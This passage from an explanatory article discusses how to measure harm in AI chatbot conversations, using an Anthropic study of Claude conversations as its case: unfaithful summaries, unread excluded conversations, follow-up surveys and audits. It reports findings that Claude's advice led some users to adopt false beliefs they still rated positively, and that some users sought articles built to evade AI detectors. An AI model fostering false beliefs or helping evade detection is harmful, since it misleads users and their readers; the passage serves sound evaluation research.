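The summaries also revealed errors in the count. One scale was supposed to detect users who treat the AI as an authority over them, but some of the conversations it flagged showed the reverse, with users making Claude call them "Master". This was the second most common of the five types of relationship found on that scale. Another group of about 50 conversations, rated as moderate potential for distorted action, came from users who requested complete news articles for social media and wanted them to evade AI detectors. These users probably weren't losing control of their own actions, and the risk may have been greater for their readers.

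However, nobody read the raw conversations in the main sample, in order to protect users' privacy. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts and that their results are not high-precision estimates. The study lacks a random sample read by people, especially from the 1.39 million conversations that the small model excluded. If people had read 2,000 of those and found one with severe potential to distort beliefs, it would have represented almost 700 others. Anthropic could ask randomly chosen users for permission to read their conversations, although those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

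### Following up with users

Even a careful reading of a transcript can't show what happened after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so a user who regretted following Claude's advice would show up only if she said so in the same conversation. They think their figures for actual distortion are probably minimums, and they recommend interviewing users, analysing several of the same person's conversations, and running randomised trials.

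Following up with users can be a third phase of the same sample. Suppose the company in the example contacts the users behind the 100 flagged conversations that readers classed as harmful in the first period. Forty reply, and 10 of them say they were worse off because they followed the chatbot's advice. If the other 60 are similar, the advice left users worse off in about 1,250 of the 5,000 harmful flagged conversations. But they may not be similar, since people who are in hospital or dead cannot reply. If none of the 60 was worse off, the figure is 500, and if all of them were, it is 3,500. This range is much wider than the one from sampling error.

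Users may also not know that anything went wrong. Most users who had adopted false beliefs in the Claude conversations still held them and expressed no regret. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users rated conversations with signs of an adopted false belief positively more often than average. Many of these users would probably say in a survey that they were satisfied. Evidence of harm to them would have to come from relatives, doctors or court records, and collecting it would intrude on their privacy far more than reading a chat. Contacting someone in a crisis could also make the crisis worse.

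Trials avoid some of these problems because participants consent in advance and researchers can measure how they are doing before and after. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025 of sustained interaction with AI, neither of which found discernible long-term benefits to well-being. But even a trial with several thousand participants would be too small to detect an injury that affects one user in 10,000.

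Academics and regulators can seldom do such a study themselves, because they usually have no random sample of private conversations. Conversations that users donate or post online are not a substitute, because people choose which ones to share. Anthropic's researchers published their prompts and rating scales, so another company could repeat the study on its own traffic. A company could at least publish, for each period, the number of conversations, flags, readings and harmful cases in each group, so that anyone could redo the arithmetic. The public would still have to trust the company's readers. An auditor who drew the random sample and hired the readers would remove much of the need for that trust, if users' privacy could be protected.
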